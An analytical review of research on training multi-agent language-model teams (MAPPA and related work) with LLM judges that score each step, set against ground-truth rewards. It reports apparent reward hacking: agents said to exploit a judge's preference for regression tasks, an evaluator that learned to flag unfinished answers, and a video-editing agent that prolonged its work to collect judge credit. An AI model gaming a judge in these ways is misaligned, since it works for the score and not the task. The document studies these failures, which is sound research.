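Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings partly to fewer tied scores. They trained the models with GRPO, which compares eight answers to the same question. If six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the scores don't show which answer in those pairs is better. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. True-or-false grading left 26–38% of pairs tied, and ratings reduced that share in every setting.

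Ties became much more common when the weaker judge graded all the criteria in one call. For one model trained on science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%, and the share of questions where all eight answers got the same score rose from 3% to 34%. The model also did worse on both science tests.

The weaker judge produced more ties when it gave its verdict before its explanation than when it explained first, yet it trained a better model in all eight comparisons, so ties don't fully explain the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. These results mildly support the score-first order in MAPPA's printed samples, although MAPPA's judges are much stronger. Many of the differences in these experiments were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

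An experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) separates accuracy from the size of score differences more cleanly by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, but training on it produced a worse model than training on less accurate reward models whose scores were further apart. MAPPA's normalization would largely undo a squeeze that affected all scores equally, but it couldn't restore differences that were missing from the judge's scores. If the real differences were tiny, it would also magnify the noise in the scores.

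Ties are probably less harmful in MAPPA than in GRPO, because MAPPA compares each action with a whole batch. If two attempts at a task both score 0.7, each can still have a positive or negative advantage. But if their later scores also match, the two advantages will be equal, and the agent can't learn which attempt was better.

Accuracy is still a rough guide to whether a judge will help training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These thresholds don't apply directly to AgentProcessBench, because it uses three labels and scores steps instead of answers.

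A judge's accuracy can also change as the agent improves, and its accuracy before training is a poor predictor of whether agents will learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. Developers would therefore need to keep checking the judge against human labels of the agent's latest actions during training.

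## What the multi-agent training experiments found

Li and colleagues trained MAPPA teams on competition mathematics and on data science, and the teams in both experiments did better after training. One mathematics team improved by far more than chance could explain, but the data science gain was four more successful runs out of 24, which could be due to chance. Li and colleagues don't report training any team on final results alone, so neither experiment shows how much of the improvement came from scoring each step.

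### Competition mathematics

One team used Qwen3-4B for all three roles (Problem Solver, Code Executor and Verifier), and a second team used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both trained on 512 problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Each training step used 32 problems, with two attempts at each. A run of 106 steps, about six and a half passes through the problems, took 8 to 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

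Li and colleagues tested the teams on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, and on 32 problems from the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). They ran the tests at several checkpoints, which are copies of the agents saved during training. Each team made four attempts at every problem, and only the Verifier's final answer counted. The table shows the number of correct attempts, calculated from the published percentages.

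| Team | Test | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 59 of 120 (49.2%) | 80 of 120 (66.7%) |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | AIME | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 35 of 120 (29.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B, limited information | AIME | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B, limited information | AMC | 93 of 128 (72.7%) | 98 of 128 (76.6%) |

On AMC, the two teams with full information gained 7.8 and 17.2 percentage points, or 10 and 22 more correct attempts out of 128. The Qwen3-4B team started at 78.1%.

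Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each test and acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. Even a team that learned nothing would usually have a best checkpoint above its starting score. If a team's true accuracy on AIME stayed at 24.2% and researchers tested it at ten checkpoints with 120 attempts each, each score would have a standard error of up to 3.9 points. The highest of the ten scores would be, on average, about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. That is a difference of up to 6 points, compared with the 5 points the smaller model gained on AIME.

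By the same calculation, luck could account for at most about 7 of the 17.5 points the Qwen3-4B team gained, so this team almost certainly improved. The smaller of the two AMC gains is close to what luck could produce. The best AMC and AIME checkpoints may also differ, in which case no single version of the team achieved both results. Each team trained only once, and repeating the test problems makes a score more precise but can't show whether a second training run would produce a similar result.

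In the limited-information run, each agent saw only the message from the agent before it, so only the Problem Solver knew the question. The team's gains on the two tests were small enough that they could have come from choosing the best checkpoint. Even after training, this team scored lower on both tests than the untrained full-information team, in which every agent saw the question.

### More code and shorter answers

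Training also changed how the agents worked. In the limited-information run, the Code Executor ran Python more often as training went on, and the agents' responses got shorter. Li and colleagues describe similar changes in the runs with full information. They recommend tracking these behaviors as a check on the judge, because its scores can rise even when the team is not succeeding more often.

More code could well have improved the answers, since Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. But the judge is prompted to check whether the Code Executor wrote code in the right format, so training could reward the agent for writing more code even where it didn't help.

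Shorter responses matter because the 4,000-token limit includes the agents' private reasoning, and a Verifier that runs out of tokens gives no answer. The judge is also instructed to consider whether the agent stayed within the limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from agents finishing within the limit rather than reasoning better. Li and colleagues could check this by giving the untrained team a higher limit.

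### What training on final answers alone can achieve

A separate experiment with the same base model shows how far teams can improve without step scores. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming. Every agent got a reward of 1 if the team's final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The mathematics results below come from a test of 1,412 problems, using teams in which each role had its own trainable weights, as in MAPPA.

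| Qwen3-4B set-up | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46% | 67% |
| Generator, with an evaluator that can send answers back | 48% | 75% |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 53% | 68% |
| Orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer | 55% | 68% |

The teams gained between 13 and 27 points, and MAPPA's best team falls within that range at 17.5. The two experiments used different problems, token limits and algorithms, so they can't show which kind of reward works better. They do show that teams can gain this much without a judge when the answers are known. Li and colleagues would have to train the same team on final answers alone to measure what the step scores add.

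Zeng and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and reported the best checkpoints. But luck is a smaller problem here because their test is larger, and they treat differences below about two points as ties.

In a team built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the evaluator sent back 683 of the 756 wrong answers that had hit the length limit, but only 2 of the 99 wrong answers that were complete, so it had learned to spot unfinished work rather than mistakes. The generator learned to finish the cut-off answers on the next turn. At the two larger model sizes, a single agent with a longer length limit closed most of the gap to the team. These results make it more likely that MAPPA's agents, which worked under an even tighter limit, also improved partly by learning to finish their answers.

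Training agents together may not be necessary. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model alone and then used it in every role, it matched or beat the jointly trained teams with voters or workers. Only the jointly trained team with an evaluator did better, and not in every setting.

To test whether a shared reward holds agents back, one of their control runs rewarded each voter for its own answer instead of the team's. The voters still ended up less accurate than a model trained alone, though the gap late in training was smaller. Voters work in parallel and don't depend on one another, so replacing the shared reward may help more in a sequence like MAPPA's, where one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input.

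### Correct answers in the last agent's scores

In both experiments, the judge received the correct answer or the measured results when it scored the last agent's final action, so neither experiment tested MAPPA entirely without ground truth.

This matters especially in mathematics. With full information, the Verifier sees the original problem, so it can solve it if the earlier agents fail, and only its answer counts. The team's score could rise because training with correct answers made the Verifier better at mathematics, even if the other two agents learned little.

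In the limited-information run, the Verifier couldn't see the problem, and the gain on AIME fell from 17.5 points to 5.8. This is weak evidence that the Verifier had produced much of the larger gain. But working without the question makes the task harder for the Code Executor too, and noise could account for part of the difference.

A run without ground truth would be easy to set up. The mathematics prompt already allows for a missing answer, so the program would only have to leave it out for the Verifier, as it does for the other agents. If the team still improved by a similar amount, that would be good evidence that the training can work on tasks without an answer key. Li and colleagues could also test each trained agent in an otherwise untrained team to show which agents had improved.

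### Data science

The data-science team trained on 64 tasks from DSBench, a collection of data-science problems. Li and colleagues held out six more tasks, four in classification and two in regression, which the team attempted four times each. A run counts as a success if it produces predictions that the program can evaluate, regardless of their quality.

| Successful runs | Before training | After 11 passes | After 21 passes |
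|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Regression | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Total | 12 of 24 (50.0%) | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |

The published gain of 16.7 points is the difference between the first two columns. Li and colleagues chose the 11th pass because success was highest there. If the team had never improved, testing it after each of the 21 passes would still have given a best result of up to 16 or 17 successes out of 24 on average. The success rate alone therefore isn't evidence that the team learned anything.

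The figures for the quality of the predictions look more impressive. The conference abstract, *MAPPA*, reports improvements of "up to 47%". That number is the fall in the average error on regression tasks, from 23.2% to 12.3% of the range of true values. But the average includes failed runs, which count as an error of 50%. Working it out from the individual runs shows where the improvement came from:

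before training: (5 × 7.1% + 3 × 50%) / 8 = 23.2%

after 11 passes: (7 × 6.9% + 1 × 50%) / 8 = 12.3%

The error in completed runs barely changed, from 7.1% to 6.9%. Almost all of the improvement came from two more runs producing usable predictions, so it isn't separate evidence from the success rate. Counting failures is reasonable, since a pipeline that crashes is useless, but the 47% mostly measures reliability. The predictions themselves had improved by the 21st pass, when the error in completed runs was 5.7%, although this figure comes from seven runs on two datasets.

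In classification, accuracy in completed runs rose from 69% to 89%, while the F1 score rose only from 0.29 to 0.31. This can happen when a model increasingly predicts the most common class, which gives high accuracy if nearly all cases belong to that class. The averages also cover different runs, seven before training and nine after 11 passes. If the extra completed runs were on an easier set of data, average accuracy would rise without any improvement in the models.

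The judge's own scores improved mainly for one agent.

| Agent | Before training | After 11 passes | After 21 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 5.43 | 5.09 | 5.60 |
| Modeler | 4.55 | 5.28 | 5.10 |
| Analyst | 5.56 | 7.24 | 7.17 |

The Analyst is the only agent whose scores drew on measured results. It may have improved because those results made its training more effective, or because the earlier agents handed it better files. The Data Engineer's score was lowest when the team was most successful, so the judge's scores for that agent did not closely track the team's results.

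Descriptions of the experiment disagree on details needed to repeat it. Li and colleagues name two different judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. They also write that the team attempted each held-out task twice, but their results cover 24 runs on six tasks, which matches the four attempts given in *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*. The project page also gives a limit of four turns for each agent, whereas the paper gives limits of three, five and two. The disagreement about the judge matters most, because readers who don't know which judge was used can't tell how strong a judge the method needs.

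### The drift toward regression tasks

After the 11th pass, the team still succeeded on seven of eight regression runs, and its errors on them kept shrinking. Its success rate on classification fell back to where it had started, although the classification runs it completed were still 89% accurate.

Li and colleagues measured how much higher the judge scored regression tasks than classification tasks. The table shows this gap for each agent, in points out of ten, and the last column shows averages calculated from their figures.

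| Stage of training | Data Engineer | Modeler | Analyst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| After 11 passes | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| After 21 passes | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.15 |

According to the project page, the agents "discovered and exploited" this preference. The forum post *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai* likewise says they "optimized for the coach, not the task."

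It is hard to see how the agents could have exploited the preference. They don't choose their tasks, so they would have had to change how they work on a classification task, for example by treating the categories as numbers to predict. Li and colleagues describe no such behavior.

The gaps don't fit the explanation well either. The paper cites the Data Engineer's widening gap as a match for the drift, but the Analyst's gap shrank by more than half over the same period. The average gap was the same after training as before. The preference was also present from the start, and for the first 11 passes the team got better at both kinds of task.

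A simpler explanation is that MAPPA's batch comparison tends to reinforce whatever the agents do on tasks the judge scores higher and discourage whatever they do on the others. This probably makes their work steadier on regression and more erratic on classification, which fits the team finishing fewer classification runs but being as accurate as before on those it finishes.

Under this explanation, an agent's gap matters more when it takes more turns, because the algorithm adds up its later scores. If the Data Engineer used all three of its turns, the return on its first action would have been about 3.5 points higher on regression tasks before training and 5 points higher at the end. If the Analyst used both of its turns, the difference would have fallen from 3.6 points to 1.5. The extra classification failures should then come mainly from the Data Engineer rather than the Analyst, which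 Li and colleagues could check in their records of the failed runs.

The mechanical explanation doesn't fully account for the timing, because the batch comparison had favored regression since the first pass. Perhaps the team first learned habits that help with every task, such as saving the right files, and the distortion showed only after those gains stopped.

Normalizing each kind of task separately would test this explanation. If the drift disappeared, the batch comparison would be the likely cause. Continued drift alone wouldn't prove that the agents were exploiting the judge, because tasks can still differ in how far the agent's learning has progressed, as *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

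The judge may have scored regression actions higher because they were better, rather than because of bias. Before training, the team succeeded in 63% of regression runs and 44% of classification runs. The project page calls the regression and classification actions it compares "equivalent", but actions on different datasets are hard to equate. People could check whether the regression work was better by rating a sample of both kinds without seeing the judge's scores.

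There may also have been little drift to explain. Classification success fell by two runs, which could both have been attempts at the same task. And because Li and colleagues picked the 11th pass for its high success rate, later results would probably have been lower even if the agents hadn't changed. The shrinking regression errors are better evidence of a lasting trend, but they show only that regression kept improving, not that this made classification worse.

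Teams trained without a judge can also get worse late in training. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, several teams with separate weights declined after their peak even though they trained only on correct answers. The decline mostly came from roles with several copies working in parallel, which MAPPA doesn't have, but one team without such a role also declined.

### A judge that remembers its scores

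Li and colleagues proposed giving the judge a memory. With a record of having scored regression higher, the judge could check whether it was creating an imbalance. It could also change what it rewards during training, first favoring runs that finish and later good predictions.

*Agent-as-a-Coach*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, implements the first part of this. The judge can look up its earlier scores and running statistics, check whether it favors one kind of task, and write notes to read in later calls. It can also use tools and take several turns before giving a score. *Agent-as-a-Coach* tested this judge on the same kind of data-science team, again built on Qwen3-4B.

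The abstract calls the results preliminary and gives no success rates. It reports that performance on classification and regression oscillated, with one improving as the other got worse. It interprets this as the judge rebalancing the two kinds of task, and states that a judge without memory "cannot generate" such a pattern.

That claim is too strong. The judge in MAPPA's original run had no memory, yet regression performance improved while classification performance declined after the 11th pass. Each agent also uses the same weights for both kinds of task, so an update that helps with one can undo progress on the other. Repeated swings would be better evidence that a judge is correcting itself than a single divergence, but they could still have other causes.

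Even if the judge did cause the oscillations, they aren't necessarily an improvement. Its statistics describe past work, so the agents may already have changed by the time the statistics show that classification has fallen behind, and the judge could keep correcting for too long. If the correction works, the swings should shrink over time and the average result on both kinds of task should rise. Showing this would require success rates for both kinds of task and a comparison run in which the judge had no memory.

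If the judge corrects itself by adding a point to every classification score, the effect is much the same as normalizing each kind of task separately, which requires no memory or extra calls. If it tries to give both kinds of task the same average score, it may overrate classification work that really is worse. A memory would be more useful for changing what the judge looks for. For example, if the Analyst keeps failing on the same type of file, the judge could score that part of the work more strictly.

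### Replications and related systems

No independent replication of MAPPA appears to have been published. Zhang's survey of credit assignment lists it among the methods for teams of agents but does not test it. MAPPA's code is public and builds on *MARTI* (2026), a framework for training teams of language models that accepts both rule-based rewards and rewards from a language model. In MARTI's mathematics experiments, trained teams did better than a single agent with the same amount of computation per problem.

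One of the comparison methods in *PAIR* (2026) trains a single agent with a similar reward. GPT-4o-mini scores every step from 1 to 10, and GRPO uses the scores as the reward. The paper reports averages over three training runs, which MAPPA's experiments lack. GPT-4o-mini is also used for the final evaluation, but this is separate from the step scoring. The evaluation prompt is the same for every method and includes only the task, the correct answer and the agent's final answer.

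Several other projects train teams with rewards for individual agents or steps, without using a frontier judge as MAPPA does. MAPoRL, a 2025 method that Li and colleagues discuss, trains agents to debate a problem over several turns. A verifier scores both the correctness of their answers and the quality of the discussion, but training the verifier requires correct answers. *MATPO-PR* trains one model to play several roles and adds process rewards to an earlier method, MATPO. Its developers report a relative improvement of 7.81%, which would be about three percentage points if MATPO solved 40% of tasks.

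*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner and the agents that carry out its plans. SHARP bases part of each agent's reward on its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across every order in which the agents could join the team. Suppose the planner alone succeeds 20% of the time, the worker alone never succeeds, and together they succeed 80% of the time. The planner adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 80 if it joins the worker, for an average of 50. The worker adds 0 if it comes first and 60 if it joins the planner, for an average of 30. The two values add up to the team's 80%. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, SHARP combines this credit with a reward for the whole team and process rewards for using tools. The Shapley value is calculated from measured results rather than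 a judge's opinion, so it requires a way to tell whether the team succeeded.

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trains teams with rewards based on comparing their solutions with those of another policy, the comparator. On writing, programming, tool use and travel planning, the teams came close to the results of training with well-specified rewards. A larger comparator did not necessarily help. The paper attributes this partly to differences in information and partly to solutions that the agents being trained can't produce. A comparator supplies alternative solutions instead of scores, so the finding applies only loosely to MAPPA. But a judge could cause a similar problem if it gave high scores only to work that a small agent never produces, since training can reinforce only what the agent sometimes does.

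## Judge scores compared with ground-truth rewards

The best evidence on how judge scores compare with ground-truth rewards comes from single-agent experiments, because Li and colleagues didn't train a MAPPA team on final results alone. Most of these experiments add judge scores to an outcome reward instead of replacing it, and the results depend heavily on how researchers combine the two.

| | Ground-truth outcome reward | Judge scores |
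|---|---|---|
| Signals per attempt | One | One per action |
| Usual kind of error | Noise, which averages out over many attempts | Bias, which adds up |
| Tasks covered | Those with a result that a program can check | Any task with a record the judge can understand |
| Main cost | Building the answer key or tests | Calling the judge throughout training |
| What an agent can exploit | Gaps in the check | Anything that impresses the judge |

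### The faults of ground truth

An outcome reward can score an attempt's result correctly but most of its steps incorrectly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CriticSearch* for agents that answer questions with a search engine. They compared several kinds of automatic labels with human labels for each turn of 20 attempts. Labels that gave every turn the attempt's final result agreed least with the human labels, and labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most, at about 80%.

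In one example, the agent reaches the correct answer but makes redundant searches on the way, and an outcome reward reinforces those searches along with the useful ones. If the extra searches are harmless, the effect mostly averages out over many attempts. A bad method that often gives the right answer is a bigger problem, because outcome rewards reinforce it however many attempts there are.

Ground-truth rewards also provide no training signal when every attempt at a task fails, which is likely on hard tasks. If an agent answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer (0.95⁸ = 0.66).

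Answer keys can be too narrow as well. In one task from the video-editing experiment below, the agent puts shots from a film in order, and its score depends on how closely the order matches the released trailer. A different order might work just as well but would score lower. The researchers found one case where four orders were acceptable and changed the scoring for that case only.

### Training a video editor with and without a judge

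In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit movie trailers. One run used outcome rewards alone, and others added a process judge. They made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept six of the films for testing. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, could inspect frames, analyze audio and run commands.

| Task | What the agent does | What determines the outcome score |
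|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks shots from a pool | Overlap with the shots in the real trailer |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | Agreement with the real trailer's order |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | 40% measured timing, 60% mostly a judge's ratings |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions | A judge's ratings only |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the finished edits. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the agent's turns in blocks of ten. It gave +1 for a turn that made progress or found relevant new information, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error or pointless repetition. The reward for each turn averaged three of these judgments. The advantage of a turn was then

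A = A_outcome + λ × A_process

The agent attempts each task eight times. A_outcome compares an attempt's result with the results of the other seven. A_process compares a turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts. The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores count. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and another lowered it to zero partway through.

Each run had 50 updates. The table gives average scores on 81 test tasks, which the agent attempted four times each. The last two rows come from runs without reward, in which the agent learned to imitate a copy of itself that had extra information.

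| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Outcome plus judge, fixed weight | 0.482 | about 0.46* | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Outcome plus judge, fading weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Imitation, copy given the reference answer | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
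| Imitation, copy given suggestions for each turn | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

*Calculated from the other scores in the row.

With a fixed weight, the agent scored lower than with outcome-only training on every task except Fine Cut. On Content Selection, it scored below the untrained model and barely above the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

The main problem was that the agent often didn't finish.

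| Training | Turns per attempt | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus judge, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus judge, fading weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

An attempt could last at most 100 turns, and an agent that submitted no valid file scored 0. If every attempt that hit a limit had scored 0, the others would have averaged about 0.60, well above the overall score of any run in the table. Their true average is probably lower, since some agents may have saved a file before they ran out of turns. But the calculation suggests that the agent hadn't become worse at editing.

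The judge's instructions may explain why the agent kept going. Looking at another frame could earn +1 for new information, while routine file operations earned 0 and producing a valid file wasn't enough for credit. At any step, the agent could therefore score higher by inspecting more footage than by writing up its answer. MAPPA's incentive to take extra actions is different because it comes from adding up scores. Zhao and colleagues didn't add up the scores, and their agent still learned to prolong its work.

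With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising even though the outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the outcome reward on training tasks averaged 0.257 with the fixed weight, 0.356 with outcome rewards alone and 0.394 with the fading weight.

The fading run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs had the same history up to that point. From then until update 30, the weight at update u was

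λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

This falls quickly, to 0.36 after one update and 0.06 after five. From update 30 onward, the agent trained on outcomes alone. It still inspected far more footage than the outcome-only agent, but it usually finished. Its score on Fine Cut was 45% higher than the outcome-only agent's, which accounts for most of its overall lead. It did slightly worse on Content Selection and Rough Cut.

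Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefits most because its attempts are long and mix good turns with bad ones. An outcome reward treats all turns in an attempt alike, so it should work worst where good and bad turns are most mixed. In the untrained model's attempts at Fine Cut, which averaged 87 turns, the process judge rated 17% of turns good and 36% bad. On the other tasks, it rated at least 43% good and at most 12% bad. This evidence is indirect, because the ratings come from the same judge whose usefulness they are supposed to explain.

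Fine Cut also has the weakest ground truth. One Gemini model rated its outcomes and another judged its steps, so part of the gain could reflect preferences the two models share. On the two tasks that a program scores without a judge, fading the weight produced one gain of 0.052 and one loss of 0.017, on about 15 test tasks each. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The collapse with the fixed weight, at least on Content Selection, is much too large to be due to chance.

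They also chose when to start reducing the judge's weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer with a new task wouldn't know the right moment in advance, but could watch the outcome reward and reduce the judge's weight when that reward stalls. MAPPA has no separate outcome reward, so its developers couldn't detect the problem this way, and fading the judge would remove most of their training signal. Its low turn limits leave less room for this failure, though.

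### Giving the judge the correct answer

A judge can also use ground truth directly. If it is given the correct answer and the finished attempt, it can identify which steps led toward the answer, which is easier than predicting which steps will be useful.

CriticSearch does this for search agents. After each attempt, a language model reads the question, the whole attempt and the correct answer, then labels every search Good or Bad. The Good searches share one unit of credit equally, and the Bad ones get none. Because the total is fixed, an agent can't collect more credit by making more searches. Training then combines this credit with the usual outcome advantage:

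A = 0.25 × search credit + 0.75 × A_outcome

Suppose a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.8, and the judge labels its three searches Good, Bad and Good. Each Good search gets a credit of 0.5 and an advantage of −0.475, while the Bad search gets an advantage of −0.6. Training discourages all three searches, but the Bad one most. The outcome usually determines whether training encourages or discourages an attempt, and the judge's labels adjust how strongly it does so for each search.

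*HindSearch* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to produce written criticism instead of labels. Its judge reads only failed attempts and explains in at most 50 words what the agent should have done. In one case, the agent was asked who directed the 1985 film *Brazil*. It searched for "director of Brazil", found pages about the country and its filmmakers, and named a Brazilian director. The judge pointed out that the agent had confused the film with the country and suggested adding "1985 film" to the search.

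A frozen copy of the starting model, but not the agent, is given this criticism and then estimates how likely it would have been to write each word of the agent's searches. This part of training raises the agent's probability for a word if the copy gave it a higher probability than the agent did, and does nothing if the copy gave it a lower one. The agent therefore learns which parts of its own failed searches still make sense in light of the criticism, rather than practicing the corrected search. The criticism works like a set of scores for each word.

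Both projects tested what happens when the judge isn't given the correct answer. The table shows the average percentage of questions that the agents answered exactly right. HindSearch's outcome-only figure comes from Search-R1, an earlier method and the strongest one in the comparison.

| Project | Outcome reward only | Plus judge without the answer | Plus judge with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
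| CriticSearch, 7-billion-parameter agent | 35.3 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| HindSearch, 3-billion-parameter agent | 33.6 | 34.7 | 39.4 |

In HindSearch, the judge improves the result by 1.1 points when it doesn't have the correct answer and by 5.8 points when it does. A second training run of the full method reached 39.2, so the larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge also has to be capable. When a 7-billion-parameter judge was used instead of the usual 27-billion-parameter one, the result fell to 34.8, even though the smaller judge had the answer.

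CriticSearch's averages show the same pattern, but most of the apparent benefit of giving the judge the answer comes from Bamboogle, a test of only 125 questions. Giving the judge the answer raised the Bamboogle score from 41.6% to 47.2%, a difference of seven questions. On the other three tests combined, a judge without the answer improved the average from 33.5 to 34.9, and giving it the answer added only about half a point more. Some of the judge's benefit also came from more stable training. Outcome-only training collapsed after about 400 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used the last checkpoint before a collapse.

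On balance, these results suggest that judges are most useful for explaining a result that is already known. The judge uses the fact that an answer was wrong to provide information about individual searches. This is more encouraging for tasks with answer keys than for tasks without them. Even the runs in the middle column had an outcome reward based on the correct answer, so they don't show what a judge can do alone.

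Giving a judge the answer can also make its scores unfair. For the *Brazil* question, the judge also suggested searching for "Terry Gilliam Brazil 1985", which an agent without the answer couldn't have written because it includes the director's name. A judge that scores agents against such searches may penalize them for lacking information they had no way to get. Liu and colleagues argue that leaked answers don't explain their results, since the agent improved as much on five sets of questions it hadn't trained on as on the two it had. MAPPA avoids the problem for most actions by having its judge score whether an action was sensible given the information the agent had.

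Gradually reducing the judge's influence rescued the video-editing agent but made HindSearch worse in intermediate tests, possibly because HindSearch's judge is less able to mislead the agent. Its criticism depends on the correct answer and carries a small weight. It also applies only to failed attempts, so the judge's influence already shrinks as the agent improves.

### Training without any ground truth

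An early experiment shows that agents can learn from a judge's ratings without an answer key, at least on short tasks. In *Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2024), agents attempted 220 requests that required calling web services, such as a weather forecast. The judge, Yi-34B, rated each attempt as a whole, and the agents learned to imitate the top 10%. The researchers repeated this for several rounds.

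People then checked the agents' answers to 95 new requests. A six-billion-parameter agent improved from 10.5% to 47.5%, slightly above the 43.2% that the judge model scored when it did the tasks itself. Part of the gain probably came from learning how to call the services at all, since a better prompt alone raised a model of the same size to 18.9%.

In a sample of 100 attempts, the judge approved 35 of the 36 successes but also 15 of the 64 failures, so 30% of the attempts it approved had failed. Training only on the highest-rated attempts probably excluded some of these failures. Gong and colleagues used the judge to pick whole attempts for the agents to imitate, not to score single steps. The agents therefore never imitated low-rated attempts and had less opportunity to exploit small differences in the scores.

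For open-ended writing, even people can't produce an answer key. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-a-Coach* that judges should teach through written advice here, because a score discards most of the judge's assessment. A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of information. Advice of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to about 17,600 bits, though Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the useful amount may be far smaller.

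One experiment compared two kinds of feedback, ratings and written advice, on 7,500 real requests to chatbots. In both versions, the feedback model read the agent's response and a rubric that GPT-4o had written for that request. In the first version, it rated the response from 1 to 10, and GRPO used the rating as the reward. In the second, it wrote general advice for similar requests, such as using concrete sensory details in travel writing. A frozen copy of the starting model read the advice along with the request, and training moved the agent's word probabilities toward the copy's. This taught the agent to write as if it had read the advice.

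The table shows scores out of 100 on new requests from the same source.

| Agent | Feedback model | Before training | Rubric ratings | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 78.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Itself | 75.7 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | 75.7 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

With four other tests included, written advice did better in 18 of 20 comparisons, tied in one, and did worse in one. The largest gaps were on WildBench, a test with real user requests, where written advice led by 2.8 to 5.9 points. But GPT-4o graded all of these tests, so the results show which agent GPT-4o rated higher. Ye and colleagues report similar trends with a stronger grader but give no figures.

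A smaller experiment weakens the argument that the amount of information matters. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent scored 64.8 before training, 67.7 with ratings and 68.6 with written advice. When the frozen copy read only the rubric, with no comments on the agent's response, the agent reached 68.1, so most of the gain over the untrained agent didn't depend on the feedback model reading the response. When the copy read the full critique, which contains more text than the advice, the agent reached only 67.9. The training method and the style of the text seem to matter at least as much as the amount of information.

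Written advice appeared to reduce overfitting to the judge. Compared with training on advice, training on ratings improved scores more on the requests used in training but less on new ones. An agent that learns from advice has no score to maximize, although a biased judge would still give biased advice.

These experiments covered single responses, without tools or a sequence of actions. In the video-editing study, a similar technique failed badly with an agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested the next action at every turn, a frozen copy of the model received the suggestion, and the agent learned to match the copy's probabilities. The agent's overall score dropped from 0.284 to 0.044. Its written reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and in a third of attempts it didn't look at any images.

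The copy may have needed little reasoning because the suggestion already told it what to do. The agent would then have learned to skip the reasoning too, even though it had no suggestions when tested. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The general advice that Ye and colleagues used leaves more of the thinking to the copy, which may be why their agents didn't collapse in the same way. So far there is little evidence that written feedback works better than scores for agents that take many steps.

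### What judging costs

By Li and colleagues' estimate, the $50 to $150 in judge fees for a MAPPA mathematics run pays for 3,000 to 10,000 calls. That number of calls looks too low for the settings they report:

106 steps × 32 problems × 2 attempts × 3 to 9 calls = about 20,000 to 61,000 calls

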